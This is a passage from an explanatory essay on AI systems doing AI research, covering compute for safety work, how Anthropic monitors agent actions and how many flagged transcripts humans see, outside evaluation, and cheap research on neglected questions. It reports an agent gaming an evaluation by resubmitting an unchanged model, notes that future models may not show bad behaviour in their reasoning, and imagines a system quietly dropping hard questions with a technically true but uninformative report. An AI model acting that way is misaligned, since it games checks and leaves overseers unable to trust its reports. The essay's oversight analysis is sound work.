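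Companies also control most of the computing power. In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its computing power for AI research on safety. The share was about 12% for research carried out by AI itself. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* reports that Anthropic calls these figures conservative, because it counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. Safety research may also need less computing power than training large models. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) want developers to track whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety. One week's figures can't show this.

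### Would the logs show a system's reasons?

Historians waited decades for the tobacco documents, and Hickson's letters about sugar survived only because someone kept them in an archive. An automated researcher, by contrast, can record every step as it works. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any time, and a monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out.

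Nobody could read every transcript. Raj reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and that people receive about 50 of the highest-priority cases, or one in 2,000. This kind of monitoring is also designed to catch dangerous actions, so there is nothing for it to block when an agent never starts work on a question.

Logs can reveal an intention if the system writes it down. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one agent described resubmitting an unchanged model as "just a lottery" and concluded that repeating it was rational. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that monitoring caught most of the cheating in that study, because the model's bad behaviour still tends to appear in its written reasoning, but it warns that this may not be true of future models. A system that drops the five hard questions because they have produced nothing might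 write only that it is continuing with the most productive ones. That would be true, but a reader would learn very little from it about what was lost by dropping the others.

Researchers can rerun an automated researcher under different conditions, which historians can't do with Hickson. They could give copies of the same system the same 20 questions, offering some copies equal credit for every result and others 30 times as much for results on the five hard questions. If the extra credit led copies to take up the hard questions, credit would explain the neglect. If they still avoided one, the researchers would have a reason to look for another cause. The test isn't conclusive, because the system might notice it was being tested or be unable to study that question. But it would come much closer to showing what would have happened without the incentive than any evidence available for the tobacco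 or sugar companies.

Outsiders can do this only if the developer lets them. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says that evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies. The evidence in these releases can also be weak. In May 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey of how staff used the model, and the survey's sample was too small and its questions were not detailed enough (METR 2026).

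Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its employees. These evaluators would see far more than the historians of tobacco did, and much sooner. They could best judge the research agenda if they were allowed to ask which questions the company had left out, as well as whether its published findings were accurate.

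### Cheap research could fill the gaps

Public funders could afford only a few trials like ALLHAT and CATIE. Automation could also help here, because if research becomes much cheaper, they could study many neglected questions on a small budget.

Anthropic's experiment with nine copies of Claude cost about $22 per agent for each hour of research, including the cost of training models. At that rate, a ten-hour run would cost $220. In the invented example, a verified result on one of the hard questions takes 100 runs on average, so it would cost about $22,000, roughly what Chen and colleagues would have paid a human researcher for 150 hours at $150 an hour. One result on each of the five questions would cost about $110,000. A government or a charity could easily find that much money, even if the system that follows credit would never spend it.

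Some evidence suggests that people already use AI for work they would otherwise skip. In a survey of Anthropic's own staff, employees said that 27% of the work they did with Claude's help would not have been done otherwise. This included exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand, but also optional extras such as interactive charts. Staff may also misjudge what they would have done without Claude.

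People can also assign the questions, as they did in every experiment described above. Assigning them doesn't seem to hurt the agents' performance. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from ideas written by human researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups reached similar scores. Anthropic's nine copies did better when each had a different starting point, but worse when the researchers prescribed a detailed workflow. This suggests that people can set the question and leave the method to the agents.

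People's dependence on chatbots, one of the neglected subjects from the last section, shows how this could work. Chen and colleagues had agents improve two larger models on ten dimensions at once, including emotional reliance, and the agents reduced it in both models. The audit used conversations simulated by another AI model, so it can't show whether real people would become less dependent on a chatbot after a year. Still, the agents worked on the subject because someone had listed it and found a way to score it.

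AI agents help less with questions that are slow to answer, such as the long-term effects of chatbots on students, because running more agents doesn't shorten the wait for results. Chen and colleagues expect similar delays in research on AI systems themselves, since some failures may appear only after a system has worked on its own for days. They worry that progress on alignment could then fall behind progress on capabilities, where results come faster. They suggest training models to forecast the results of slow experiments, so that researchers can run the most promising ones first. The forecasts would be easiest to check on questions that already have many results, so this approach could again favour questions that are quick to answer.

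Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent periodically produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found, so that people can keep up with it. This would help with volume, but even a perfect summary of the 200 results in the example would contain nothing on the five hard questions, because none of the results addressed them.

A developer could address this more directly by publishing its agents' list of questions, with the number of runs each question received and how many produced a result. In the example, readers would see five questions with no runs and could ask why. They could also suggest questions missing from the list, which nobody can do by checking the 200 results.
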